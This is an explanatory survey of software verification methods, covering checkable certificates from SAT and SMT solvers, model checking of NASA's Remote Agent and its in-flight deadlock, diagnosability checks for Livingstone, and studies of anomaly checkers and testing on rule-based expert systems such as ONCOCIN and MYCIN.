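The first line adds clause 5, which contains variable 1, and gives clauses 1 and 2 as the reason, with a zero ending each list. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, and gives clauses 5, 3 and 4 as the reason.

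Both formats also allow some steps that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable *x* as shorthand for "a and b". The clauses that define *x* do not follow from the formula, because *x* does not appear in it, but they keep a satisfiable formula satisfiable because *x* can always take the value of "a and b".

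### Who checks the checker

An LRAT checker does no searching, so it can be small enough to prove correct. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that the format made possible an efficient checker verified in the proof assistant ACL2, and that checking an LRAT certificate can now be faster than solving the problem.

Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, built a tool that reads a certificate while the solver is still writing it and turns the result into a Lean theorem. On a geometry problem about empty hexagons among points in the plane, the tool checked 174 terabytes of certificates without storing any of them. This approach takes more computing time. On one smaller certificate, the tool needed about 15 times as much as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

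Many people use checkers that nobody has verified. Philipp compared some of these with verified checkers and found that lrat-check, which comes with the widely used checker drat-trim, accepted a final step even if the clauses it listed led to no contradiction, or if it listed no clauses. It therefore accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable. The verified checkers rejected every bad certificate.

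### Certificates from SMT solvers

SMT solvers are harder to check because they also reason about numbers, strings and other data, and rewrite the formula before solving it. Suppose a formula requires x + y ≤ 4, x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2. Assigning true or false to each inequality doesn't expose the contradiction. In Philipp's format, the certificate supplies a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker scales each inequality by its multiplier and adds the results. Here each multiplier is 1, and the last two inequalities add up to x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts the first. Each kind of data needs its own rules, and the cvc5 solver's proof format had more than 662 rules in 2025.

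In *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) tested how many of cvc5's proofs other programs could check. They used 24,817 unsatisfiable problems involving only linear arithmetic, basic logic and functions with no fixed meaning. With their tool, which supports about 200 of cvc5's proof rules, Lean accepted 15,271 of the 21,595 proofs cvc5 produced, or 71%. Ethos, a faster but unverified checker, accepted 98% of a nearly identical set. But some accepted proofs contain holes, which are steps cvc5 doesn't justify. Without those proofs, the figures fall to 65% for Lean and 84% for Ethos. According to cvc5's *Proof format* documentation, Ethos labels such proofs "incomplete" rather than "correct".

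*Challenging Benchmarks for Diagrammatic Equivalence of Circuits in TPTP and SMT-LIB* (2026) chose cvc5 partly for its checkable proofs and excluded Z3, another leading solver, after comparing what proofs the tools could produce. Later that year, Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates and checked all 3,726 queries that arose in verifying 20 pieces of Rust software. AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a human reviewed the specifications. Checking took about as long as the original verification. Philipp's format covers what those 20 pieces needed, so the result does not show how well the method would work on other software. For example, the format does not cover strings, which Cedar's queries use.

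The field's main competition does not yet reward such proofs. The rules in Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, include a track that checks the values solvers give for satisfiable formulas, but none that checks proofs of unsatisfiability. The 2026 competition for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle sums of true-or-false variables, did check proofs of unsatisfiability. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, reports that this competition allowed proofs of up to 100 gigabytes and up to five hours to check each one.

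### What users still have to trust

With a verified checker, users no longer have to trust the solver, but they must still trust other things, most importantly the specification. Philipp's agents wrote a formal definition of a language that one verification tool uses internally, and it failed four of six independent reviews. In the fourth, a reviewer constructed a false claim that passed every automatic check. The agents' own tests had all passed each time. A specification may also require too little. Philipp's specification requires an LRAT checker to accept only certificates for unsatisfiable formulas, so a checker that secretly rejected some valid certificates would still meet it.

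The parser determines which formula the checker checks. Drat-trim reads a number that starts with a zero as octal, so it takes "-010" to mean −8 instead of −10. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second requirement is written as "-010", drat-trim reads the formula as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. It then accepts a one-line proof of a contradiction that the original formula does not contain. Philipp found another error in *Sundance* (2026), a new SMT solver for verifying programs, which ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. It could therefore report a contradiction that depended on a withdrawn assumption, and supply a certificate that a verified checker accepted because the proof was valid for the problem as the solver had misread it. To prevent this, a checker has to read the original input itself instead of relying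 on the solver's reading of it.

Translation can go wrong in the same way at an earlier stage. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, turns each program into SMT queries. Philipp knew of three faults that made the version used accept a program with a false claim. In each case, the query was unsatisfiable, so its certificate was correct. SymCert's theorems rule out such faults in the Lean translation of Cedar policies, but not in the Rust copy that runs in production.

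A verified checker must be compiled before it can run, and a compiler fault could mean that the proof no longer holds for the resulting program. Szeider's tool depends on Lean's compiler and also on its kernel, which has had faults. The checker cake_lpr avoids this weakness because its proof extends to the machine code. Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler but was about eight times faster. A proof may also fail to cover the printed result. Philipp deliberately swapped the final commands in an early version of a checker, and the altered program still passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected.

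## Exhaustive model checking of NASA's Remote Agent

Model checking covers every case automatically, without anyone having to write a mathematical proof. A program called a model checker starts from a system's initial state, works out every state that could come next, and continues until it finds no new ones. If a required property fails anywhere, the checker prints the steps that led to the failure. The method needs a model with a finite number of states, few enough for a computer to explore.

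It suits programs that run several tasks at once, because their steps can interleave in a different order on every run.

### A deadlock in eight states

Suppose task A waits for a signal from task B and then replies, while B sends the signal and then waits for the reply. A signal wakes a task only if that task is already asleep, so A first checks whether the signal has arrived, and goes to sleep if it has not. The two tasks can reach eight states:

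| State | Task A | Task B | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about to check | about to signal | 2 (A finds no signal) or 3 (B signals) |
| 2 | about to sleep | about to signal | 4 (A falls asleep) or 5 (B signals) |
| 3 | about to check | waiting for the reply | 6 (A finds the signal) |
| 4 | asleep | about to signal | 6 (B's signal wakes A) |
| 5 | about to sleep | waiting for the reply | 7 (A falls asleep) |
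| 6 | about to reply | waiting for the reply | 8 (A replies) |
| 7 | asleep | waiting for the reply | none |
| 8 | finished | finished | none |

State 8 is the intended ending. State 7 is a deadlock, in which each task waits for the other forever. The only route to it is 1, 2, 5, 7, in which A finds no signal, B signals before A goes to sleep, and A then sleeps, waiting for a signal that B has already sent.

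The usual fix is a critical section, a group of steps that no other task can interrupt. If A's check and sleep are in the same critical section, A goes straight from state 1 to state 4. This eliminates states 2, 5 and 7, and none of the remaining five states is a deadlock.

A tester could run the faulty version thousands of times without a failure, because the failure occurs only if B's signal arrives in the brief gap after A checks and before it sleeps, and the tester does not control the timing. A model checker explores every possible order of events, including this one, however unlikely it is.

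Exhaustive model checking is difficult because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of processes, a problem researchers call state explosion. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* gives the upper limit for K processes with N states each as N to the power K. Ten tasks with ten states each can therefore have ten billion states between them.

### Three engines on one spacecraft

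The Remote Agent was the first AI software to control an operational spacecraft, NASA's Deep Space 1, in May 1999. Ground controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed list of timed commands. They could instead give the Remote Agent goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for 90% of the week.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the Remote Agent's three main parts. A planner turns the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive breaks the tasks down into commands and runs many of them at once. Livingstone, the diagnosis engine, reports the most likely failure when something goes wrong and suggests a repair. If no repair works, the executive drops the plan and requests a new one from the planner. The reasoning programs are general-purpose, but engineers write the spacecraft models by hand for each mission.

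### The study before flight

In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used a model checker called SPIN to check the part of the executive that keeps tasks from interfering with each other. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes the work. A task that needs the camera on records this in a table of locks, so that no other task can switch the camera off. If the camera goes off anyway, a background program called the daemon has to detect this and interrupt every task that depends on the camera.

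The executive was written in Lisp, which SPIN cannot read, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of it by hand as a 500-line model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and limited the number of tasks. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks and the checking about one week. SPIN typically ran for 20 seconds or less on models with 3,000 to 200,000 states.

The group checked two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition stops holding, every task that relies on it must end. They found five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice. The four serious errors all occurred when tasks interleaved in ways the programmers had not expected.

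In one of the errors, the daemon checked for new changes, found none and went to sleep. If a change arrived between the check and the sleep, its wake-up signal was lost, as in state 5 of the table, and the daemon slept through the change. The group recommended putting the check and the sleep in a critical section. In another error, the daemon could interrupt a task just before it released a lock, and the task then ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all of the task's code against such interruptions except the release itself.

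According to the executive's programmers, testing would probably not have found these errors. Each error found in the model was also in the Lisp code. If the model checker had found no errors, the code could still have contained some, because the group simplified it informally, without proving that the model kept all of its errors.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, its team realised that the agent had not shut down the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the agent's executive was stuck. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team stopped the experiment and had found the cause by late afternoon. Two threads of the executive were each waiting for an event that only the other could trigger.

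This had never happened in thousands of runs on the ground. Those runs were poor evidence about the flight because the timing of such tasks depends on the operating system and on what else is running, so it can differ between a test bench and a spacecraft.

The team quickly wrote a repair, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. They thought it had not been tested enough and that the deadlock was unlikely to recur. That Friday, the unpatched Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives in a new six-hour experiment.

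Havelund's group gave themselves a weekend to test whether model checking could have found the fault. They had the source code, but all they knew about the failure was that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Half the group read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and passed them to the other half without saying where they thought the fault was. By Sunday morning, the second half had written a small model in Java. Java PathFinder, a translator the group had developed after the 1997 study, converted the model for SPIN, which found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

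The faulty task kept a count of the signals it had detected. It compared this with the current count, went to sleep if the two were equal, and signalled the other task after waking. A signal that arrived between the comparison and the sleep was lost. The same error had been present in 1997 in the daemon, a different part of the executive.

The weekend was a less demanding test of model checking than it sounds, because members of both halves of the team recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. They then used SPIN to confirm their suspicion on a small fragment of code. The confirmation was still valuable, and it took little effort because such a small fragment could be simplified in about two hours.

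Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the earlier discovery did not prevent the deadlock. The 1997 study was meant to evaluate the method, so the group had neither the assignment nor the resources to check the whole executive. The programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study ended.

In the real program the counts can grow without limit, which would give SPIN infinitely many states, so the group also simplified the weekend model by making the count return to zero after two. They did not prove that this was safe. After three signals the count is back at its earlier value, so the model could in principle go to sleep when the real program would not.

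They later built a tool that replaces the counts with true-or-false facts, such as whether two counts are equal. If two counts are equal and one increases, they become unequal. When the remaining facts are not enough to determine whether two counts are now equal, the model checker explores both possibilities. Exploring both can cause false alarms, but it is meant to keep every behaviour of the original program.

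### What can go wrong in a diagnosis

Livingstone can diagnose, for example, a small circuit with a breaker, a bulb and a meter. The bulb can be working, blown or shorted, and the breaker and the meter can also fail. The controlling software can switch the breaker on or off, but it observes only the light and the meter's display. If it switches the breaker on and the light stays off, the cause may be a blown bulb or a broken breaker.

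A correct diagnosis requires an accurate model, a correct engine, and sensors that provide enough information to tell the relevant conditions apart. *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (Pecheur and Cimatti, 2002) treats this last requirement, called diagnosability, as separate from the other two. Without the meter, a blown bulb and a shorted bulb would look the same, and no improvement to the model or the engine would help. *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle* (Nelson and Pecheur) treats a lack of diagnosability as a fault in the design of the device, which may need another sensor.

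### Checking the device model

To check models without weeks of rewriting, Pecheur and Simmons, in *From Livingstone to SMV*, built a translator from Livingstone's modelling language to that of SMV, another model checker. Livingstone's model of a valve, for example, becomes statements such as these:

- If the valve is closed, the flow is off.
- If the valve is closed and receives the command to open, it is next either open or in one of its fault modes.

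The two languages are similar enough for the translation to be nearly direct, and the translator also converts SMV's results back into Livingstone's terms.

SMV can handle far more states than SPIN did in the 1997 study because it processes whole sets of them at once. For example, the formula "valve 1 is stuck" represents every state in which valve 1 is stuck, whatever the other components are doing. SMV took less than a minute to check a model with about 10^50 states, which described a plant for making rocket fuel on Mars. It helped that every state was within three steps of the start, because any component could fail at any time and few events had to happen in a fixed order.

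A component changes mode when certain conditions hold. One standard check is that, in each mode, exactly one of these conditions holds at every step. If two hold, the component has to enter two modes at once, which is a contradiction, and if none holds, the model does not determine what happens next. Using the translator, Pecheur and Simmons found several minor bugs in the Deep Space 1 models, which engineers had already tested extensively.

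Like consistency checks on drug rules, these checks compare a model only with itself, so a model in which a shorted bulb wrongly gives light could pass them all. Engineers can add requirements from physics. Nelson and Pecheur, for example, report checks that the flow into a component equals the flow out. But if a real pipe leaked, it would violate both the model and the requirement, and the result of the check would not change.

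### Two copies of the same device

Diagnosability needs a different check, because it concerns what an observer could know. In a fuller paper with the same title, Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada turn this check into an ordinary model-checking problem. They put two copies of the device model side by side and require both to receive the same commands and give the same sensor readings. The model checker then searches for two histories, called a critical pair, that leave one copy in a dangerous condition and the other in a safe one.

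They prove that an engine can always tell the two conditions apart if and only if there is no critical pair. If a critical pair exists, its two histories fit the same observations, so a correct engine has to keep both possibilities open. If none exists, an ideal engine that lists every state consistent with its observations will never list both a dangerous state and a safe one, so it can always decide.

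For the circuit, Pecheur and Cimatti asked whether an engine can always tell if the current through the bulb is dangerously high, given that everything works at the start. The answer depends on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Can the engine always tell? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of faults | No | With a dead meter, a blown bulb and a shorted bulb look the same |
| At most one fault | Yes | If the bulb has failed, the meter still works and distinguishes the two |
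| At most one fault, but the engine remembers only the last two observations | No | The engine forgets whether the breaker is on |

Cimatti and colleagues applied the test to the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental space vehicle. The model had about 800 variables, and making a second copy nearly doubled that number. Model checkers that use SMV's original method ran for 24 hours without producing an answer. A model checker that used a SAT solver handled every problem in less than two seconds. While refining one of the properties, the researchers discovered that the model lacked a statement, even though engineers had tested the model repeatedly.

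### Running the real engine

The two-copy test assumes an ideal engine. Bernard and colleagues call Livingstone's search algorithms "sound and complete" with respect to the models. But Lindsey and Pecheur point out in *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* that users can limit the search to get faster answers, and the engine may then miss the right one. Their tool, Livingstone PathFinder, therefore runs the real engine on a simulated device.

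A script determines which situations the tool explores. For the circuit, one script switches the breaker on, off and on again, and adds one of three faults: a blown bulb, a shorted bulb or a broken meter. The fault can come before, between or after the three commands, so there are four possible positions and twelve runs. The tool saves the state wherever runs diverge, so it does not have to start each one from the beginning. At each step, it gives the engine the commands and sensor readings but not the faults, and compares the engine's diagnosis with the faults it introduced.

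On the X-34 model, a larger script of this kind covered 10,216 states in a little over three hours. The number of errors depended heavily on the definition of an error. Livingstone can return several candidate diagnoses. When the test required at least one candidate to match the actual faults exactly, the tool reported 9,621 errors, but all except 137 were trivial. A stuck valve, for example, has no visible effect until someone tries to move it. Lindsey and Pecheur then required only that at least one candidate include no faults that had not occurred, and five errors remained, none of them trivial. This looser test cannot detect missed faults, since an engine that always reported "no faults" would pass.

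In one of the five, a valve stayed open after a command to close. The engine's diagnosis was a faulty position sensor or an unknown fault in the valve. Specialists resolved the problem by adjusting the model's estimates of how likely each fault was.

PathFinder also exposed a bug in the engine. When the engine returned to a saved state, it did not restore all its internal data, and it then gave wrong diagnoses. Lindsey and Pecheur explain in *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications* that the developers had added the save-and-restore feature for PathFinder. The bug is therefore weak evidence about the engine's reliability in normal use.

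The simulated device was a second copy of Livingstone, running the same model. This helps isolate the engine's mistakes, but if the model is wrong about a valve, the simulator is wrong in the same way and the tool reports no discrepancy. Lindsey and Pecheur called inaccuracies in the model a main source of problems and were studying how to connect an independent simulator. The search is also exhaustive only over the scenarios the script allows, and the X-34 model has about 10^55 possible states.

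### A planner model without time

NASA researchers also tried model checking on the planner. Pecheur describes an early experiment in which they translated a small sample model by hand and left out all timing. The model checker SMV checked it in about 0.05 seconds, while the slower tools took about 30 seconds.

Timing mattered a great deal for the real planner. In the months before the flight, Nayak and colleagues found new cases in which it could not produce a plan within its time limit. Their earlier tests had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns could take over an hour. One problem appeared only with particular combinations of the engine's start-up time, the spacecraft's turn time, and the time until it next had to take navigation pictures. A model without timing cannot represent these durations, so even an exhaustive check of it would have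 missed the problem.

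## Experiments on checking hand-written rules

A model checker needs a property to check, but the builders of a rule base often have none written down. They turn to specialists because nobody can state in advance what a good answer is in every case. Since 1982, researchers have built tools that search the rules themselves for suspicious patterns, and in the 1990s several groups measured how many faults these tools find.

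### A table of chemotherapy doses

ONCOCIN was a rule-based system that advised Stanford physicians on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols, which specify each drug, dose and visit. A new system like this may be unable to run even a simple test case until all its knowledge has been entered. In *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe a program that checks ONCOCIN's rules without running them.

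The program groups together the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of the drug Cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP. It collects every condition that any rule in the group uses, lists all combinations of their values, and works out which rules apply to each. The Cytoxan group had seven rules and three conditions, which give eight combinations:

| Blood counts low enough to reduce the dose? | Chemotherapy cycle | First cycle since significant radiation? | Rules that apply |
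|---|---|---|---|
| No | First | Yes | One |
| No | First | No | Default rule only |
| No | Later | Yes | One |
| No | Later | No | Default rule only |
| Yes | First | Yes | Two, with the same dose |
| Yes | First | No | None |
| Yes | Later | Yes | Two, with different doses |
| Yes | Later | No | None |

Every problem concerns patients with low blood counts. Where the two rules disagree, one sets the dose at 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface or the previous dose, whichever is lower. The other starts from the same figure and reduces it because of the low counts. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the patient's dose depends on which rule it tries first. If it starts with the rule that makes no reduction, the patient gets the same dose as someone with normal counts.

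For the two combinations with no rule, the program drafts one in English and leaves the dose blank for the specialist to fill in. During ONCOCIN's development, it proposed rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because someone had entered a rule under the wrong context. It once proposed a rule for a combination that made no medical sense, and the builders realised that several of their yes-or-no conditions were alternative values of a single condition. Suwa and colleagues give no counts, so their account shows that the program was useful to its builders but not how much it missed. It could not have detected a condition that every rule in the group left out, such as kidney function, because the table would have no column for it.

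### Four anomalies in six rules

Later tools look for a wider range of patterns. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, define four kinds of anomaly: redundancy, conflict (which they call ambivalence), circularity and deficiency. All four occur in this extended version of the drug-alert rules:

- Rule 1: if the order is for amoxicillin, then the order is for a penicillin.
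- Rule 2: if the order is for a penicillin and the patient is allergic to penicillin, then an alert is due.
- Rule 3: if the patient is desensitised, then no alert is due.
- Rule 4: if the order is for amoxicillin and the patient is allergic to penicillin, then an alert is due.
- Rule 5: if the patient is allergic to penicillin, then the patient wears a penicillin wristband.
- Rule 6: if the patient wears a penicillin wristband, then the patient is allergic to penicillin.

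The ordering screen offers amoxicillin and ampicillin, and staff can enter the allergy, the wristband or both.

A rule is redundant if removing it never changes the final conclusions. Rule 4 is redundant because Rules 1 and 2 already lead from amoxicillin and an allergy to an alert. A conflict exists if some valid input leads to incompatible conclusions, as happens when a desensitised patient with a recorded allergy is due to get amoxicillin. Rules 5 and 6 are circular. A backward-chaining engine trying to establish the allergy may look for the wristband, then for the allergy again, and repeat this endlessly. A deficiency is a valid input that leads to no final conclusion, such as an order for ampicillin, which no rule mentions.

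An anomaly is a sign of a possible error, but it may be harmless. Someone may have added Rule 4 deliberately as a shortcut, and then the main risk is that a colleague later changes Rule 2 and forgets Rule 4. The wristband rules are useful if nurses sometimes record only the wristband, and many engines can detect a loop. An order for a patient with no allergy leads to no conclusion, so it counts as a deficiency just as the ampicillin order does, but in this case reaching no conclusion is correct. Suwa and colleagues regarded conflict as a certain error, but O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, note that some software for building expert systems permits conflicting rules so that a system can offer several conclusions. They also warn that a rule base can contain errors that match no known anomaly.

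A rule can also be redundant because its writer meant to write something else, as Preece and colleagues point out. Perhaps whoever wrote Rule 4 meant to type "ampicillin". That mistake would explain both the redundant rule and the missing one, and deleting Rule 4 would remove the evidence of it.

Anomaly checks can catch some errors that consistency checks cannot, such as the "macrolide" slip in Rule 1 of the original two-rule base. No rule uses the conclusion "macrolide", and no rule can establish the "penicillin" that Rule 2 requires, so a checker would flag both rules as unusable. In a larger rule base that also had rules about macrolides and other penicillins, the checker might miss the same slip.

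### Following the chains

CHECK, a program that Lockheed developed in the mid-1980s, finds redundancy and conflict by comparing rules two at a time. Of the six rules, rules 2 and 4 reach the same conclusion, but one requires "penicillin" and the other "amoxicillin", so neither rule's conditions include the other's. Rules 2 and 3 reach opposite conclusions but have no condition in common. CHECK would therefore miss both the redundancy and the conflict, but it would find the loop, because it uses a separate method for loops.

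COVER, a tool from Concordia University in Montreal, starts from each final conclusion and works back to the sets of inputs that would produce it. For "an alert is due", the search runs as follows:

1. Rule 4 requires amoxicillin and an allergy. Staff can enter both, so the first set is {amoxicillin, allergy}.
2. Rule 2 requires a penicillin and an allergy. Staff cannot enter "penicillin", but Rule 1 derives it from amoxicillin, so this chain also gives {amoxicillin, allergy}.
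3. By Rule 6, a wristband can take the place of the allergy in either chain, which adds {amoxicillin, wristband}.

For "no alert is due", the only set is {desensitised}.

The redundancy is now visible because two chains start from the same inputs. Logically, the hospital could delete either Rule 2 or Rule 4. But only someone who knows about drugs would see that deleting Rule 2 would be a mistake, because Rule 2 will also cover ampicillin once another rule identifies ampicillin as a penicillin. To find the conflict, COVER combines {amoxicillin, allergy} with {desensitised} and reports a problem unless someone has declared that these facts cannot occur together.

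To find deficiencies, COVER generates combinations of inputs, starting with the smallest, and looks for any that fit none of the sets. "Ampicillin" on its own fits none, so COVER reports only "ampicillin" instead of listing it with every possible combination of the other inputs, as a full table would. COVER also combines only inputs that existing rules already connect. For one rule base with 144 rules and 49 inputs of three values each, COVER generated about 11,000 combinations, while a full table would have had about 2.4 × 10²³ rows. However, COVER may miss the absence of a rule that should connect two inputs if no existing rule connects them, which is the same problem as ONCOCIN's missing column.

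Tracing chains can take exponential time in the worst case. KB-Reducer, a similar tool from AT&T Bell Laboratories, needed ten hours to check 570 rules on a 1980s workstation. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that Boeing later used a version of KB-Reducer on seven of its own systems and found a variety of faults. None of the seven triggered the worst case, though running the tool still took a lot of computation.

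Even a full trace can miss a conflict when rules use different words for the same thing. Zhang and Luqi list 18 patterns of inconsistency, several of which involve synonyms, and each pattern can extend over chains of any length. If one rule concludes that a drug is expensive and another that it is not high-priced, a program cannot detect the conflict until someone specifies that the two terms are synonyms.

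### COVER on four working systems

COVER's developers ran it on four systems that other organisations had built for real use. Preece, who was one of those developers, gives the number of anomalies and the size of each knowledge base, counted in rules or similar objects:

| System | Purpose | Objects | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR | Diagnosing faults in an astronaut's jet backpack | 170 | 10, all of one type |
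| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes to customers | 230 | 25, of three types |
| DISPLAN | Planning health care in Britain | 405 | 66, of all four types |
| DMS1 | Diagnosing faults for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 17, of two types |

DISPLAN's 66 anomalies consisted of 40 conflicts, 17 deficiencies, 5 redundancies and 4 circularities. DISPLAN had about 16 anomalies per hundred objects, while the much larger DMS1 had fewer than two. One bad rule can produce an anomaly in every chain that passes through it, and Preece does not say how many of the anomalies were real errors, so these rates are not a reliable measure of how faulty each system was. He does say that COVER found genuine and potentially serious faults in all four systems.

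The simplest checks found the largest share of the faults. They test, for example, whether a rule or user can supply each condition and whether anything uses each conclusion. Their running time grows linearly with the number of rules, so a developer can run them after every few additions and leave chain tracing, which often took COVER several hours, until after a major change.

A patient person can do some of this work without such a tool. The foreword to the Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995) describes a pen-and-paper analysis of PAMEX, a system with 327 rules for planning road maintenance. A computer helped only with the mathematics. The analysis found programming errors that neither the developers nor the users knew about, although the foreword does not give their number or severity.

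### Three examinations of one rule base

Two other groups examined the rules for the astronaut's backpack, NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit. This allows an unusual comparison of methods on the same rules. The backpack had 24 small thrusters and two control units that could back each other up. The rule-based program, a demonstration prototype, compared the commands going into each control unit with the signals coming out to work out which unit had failed.

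In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) analysed and tested the 104 rules of a program that checks an astronaut's backpack for faults. They looked for errors already in the program and planted none. They list eleven problems, some of them only matters of style. The worst was that when more than one control was active at once, the program reported that the backpack was working correctly without having tested anything. If no control was active, it went into an endless loop. Four rules required the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the astronaut from rotating, to be off when it should have been on.

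The program also failed completely if certain rules changed places in the file. It was written in CLIPS, whose engine happened to try equally ranked rules in file order, and the programmers had relied on this despite a warning in the manual. Rushby and Crow considered the mistake reasonable, since nothing the programmers saw when running the program would have exposed it. A new version of the engine could have stopped the program from working, even with every rule unchanged.

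Lockheed ran its own checker, a successor to CHECK, on the same system. According to Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991), the software translated the 104 rules into 357 simpler ones and found four redundant rules, nine unreachable predicates and many rules that could never fire. COVER's ten anomalies were all of one type. The two tools evidently defined anomalies differently, so the count from one is a poor guide to what the other would find.

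An anomaly checker can easily find some of the problems on SRI's list. For example, rules recorded four facts that were never used, and one rule wrote "thruster" where "thrusters" was expected. Neither tool can detect the dependence on rule order, because both translate rules into statements of logic, which have no order. Preece gives this as the main reason why anomalies so often turn out not to be faults. Few real systems are purely logical, and their programmers rely on the engine to carry out steps in sequence.

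Rushby and Crow reproduced the behaviour of the backpack program, which was 1,500 lines of CLIPS, in 100 lines of BASIC. They concluded that rules were the wrong tool for the job, which was a fixed procedure. The program is therefore a poor guide to systems like MYCIN. It also cannot show what share of faults any method finds, because nobody knows how many faults it contained.

### Planting faults

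Researchers can measure a method's success rate by planting a known number of faults and counting how many it catches. Preece reviewed three studies that did this.

At the University of Minnesota, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai used a 41-rule system about the manufacture of computer chips. They planted plausible faults at three stages of its development: in the specification, in the design and in the finished rules. They then compared a simple anomaly checker with two kinds of manual testing. In function-based testing, the tester chooses inputs from the requirements, without looking at the rules. In structure-based testing, the tester chooses inputs that will exercise particular rules. These are the shares of planted faults that each method found:

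| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly checker | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based testing | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based testing | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Both kinds of testing did better than the checker at every stage. Function-based testing did better on faults in the specification and design, and structure-based testing on faults in the finished rules. This may be because a tester who tries to exercise every rule is likely to run into a mistyped one, but cannot exercise a rule that the designer left out.

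In the second study, Miller, Hayes and Mirsky at the American company SAIC got the opposite result. They planted faults in two systems from the nuclear power industry and asked groups of software developers and groups of nuclear specialists to find them. Some groups only read the rules, while others used VERITE, an improved version of COVER, or MetaCheck, a more advanced tool that existed only as a simulation. Groups with a tool found almost twice as many faults, in 18% less time, and raised half as many false alarms. VERITE's users found 59% of the planted faults and MetaCheck's users 69%, which implies that the groups without a tool found roughly a third.

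The two results are compatible because the Minnesota study compared a checker with testing, while the SAIC study compared checkers with reading, and a checker can be better than reading but worse than testing. The checkers also differed. Minnesota's only compared pairs of rules, while VERITE grew out of a tool that follows chains of rules. Minnesota's system was also so small that testers could try every possible input, which favored testing and would be impossible with a hospital's drug orders. Neither study compared a chain-tracing checker with testing on a system too large to test exhaustively.

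The third study came closer. At the University of Savoie in France, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet took a real system of 207 rules for diagnosing aerospace faults and made three faulty versions of it, each with its own set of planted faults. They ran three tools on each version:

| Tool | What it does | Share of faults found in every version |
|---|---|---|
| SACCO | Detects redundancy and conflict | At least 35% |
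| COCTO | Detects deficiency | At least 27% |
| SYCOJET | Generates tests that exercise the rules | At least 27% |
| All three | | At least 61% |

SYCOJET's tests exercised at most 46% of the rules because the researchers limited testing to save computing time, so the study probably understates how effective testing can be.

Fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool, which Preece takes as the best evidence available that developers should combine methods. The overlap is about what chance would produce. If three tools independently found 35%, 27% and 27% of the faults, together they would find about 65%, and about a third of those would be found more than once. The tools therefore don't seem to miss the same faults, which is a good enough reason to run all three. But even together they may have missed up to 39% of the faults in one version, and Preece considers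 three versions too few for statistical confidence.

A smaller experiment on ONCOCIN shows that the order of the methods can matter too. Each of its test cases describes a patient over many visits and typically contains about 200 values. Stanford researchers wrote a program called ScriptGen to generate such cases. They planted ten errors that a specialist had suggested as likely, and ScriptGen's cases exposed five. ScriptGen cannot detect redundancy, and redundancy can also hide other errors from it. In the six drug rules, for example, if Rule 1 contains the "macrolide" slip, a tester who orders amoxicillin for an allergic patient still gets an alert from Rule 4, so the test passes. An anomaly checker run before the test would have drawn attention to Rule 1.

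All these percentages depend on which faults the researchers planted. If the planted faults are easier or harder to find than real mistakes, the percentages will be misleading. Preece wanted future studies to base their faults on records of real errors, but noted that such records are scarce, partly because developers do not like to advertise their failures. He also found it almost impossible to combine the existing studies, since each used different tools, systems and faults.

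### Asking experts to judge the answers

None of these tools can check whether a rule is medically sound, so developers usually turn to experts. The simplest approach is to treat an expert's answers as correct and count how often the system agrees. MYCIN's developers instead ran a blinded trial, in which experts assessed advice from the program and from human physicians on the same cases without knowing which was which. Blinding prevented the judges from marking the program down because it was a machine or up because it was new, and it held the physicians to the same standard. MYCIN performed at the level of an expert.

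Such a result shows that the advice on the trial cases falls within the range of respectable professional opinion. It is strong evidence against gross errors in the rules applied to those cases. The advice could still be wrong, because the judges may share a mistaken belief with the specialists who supplied the rules.

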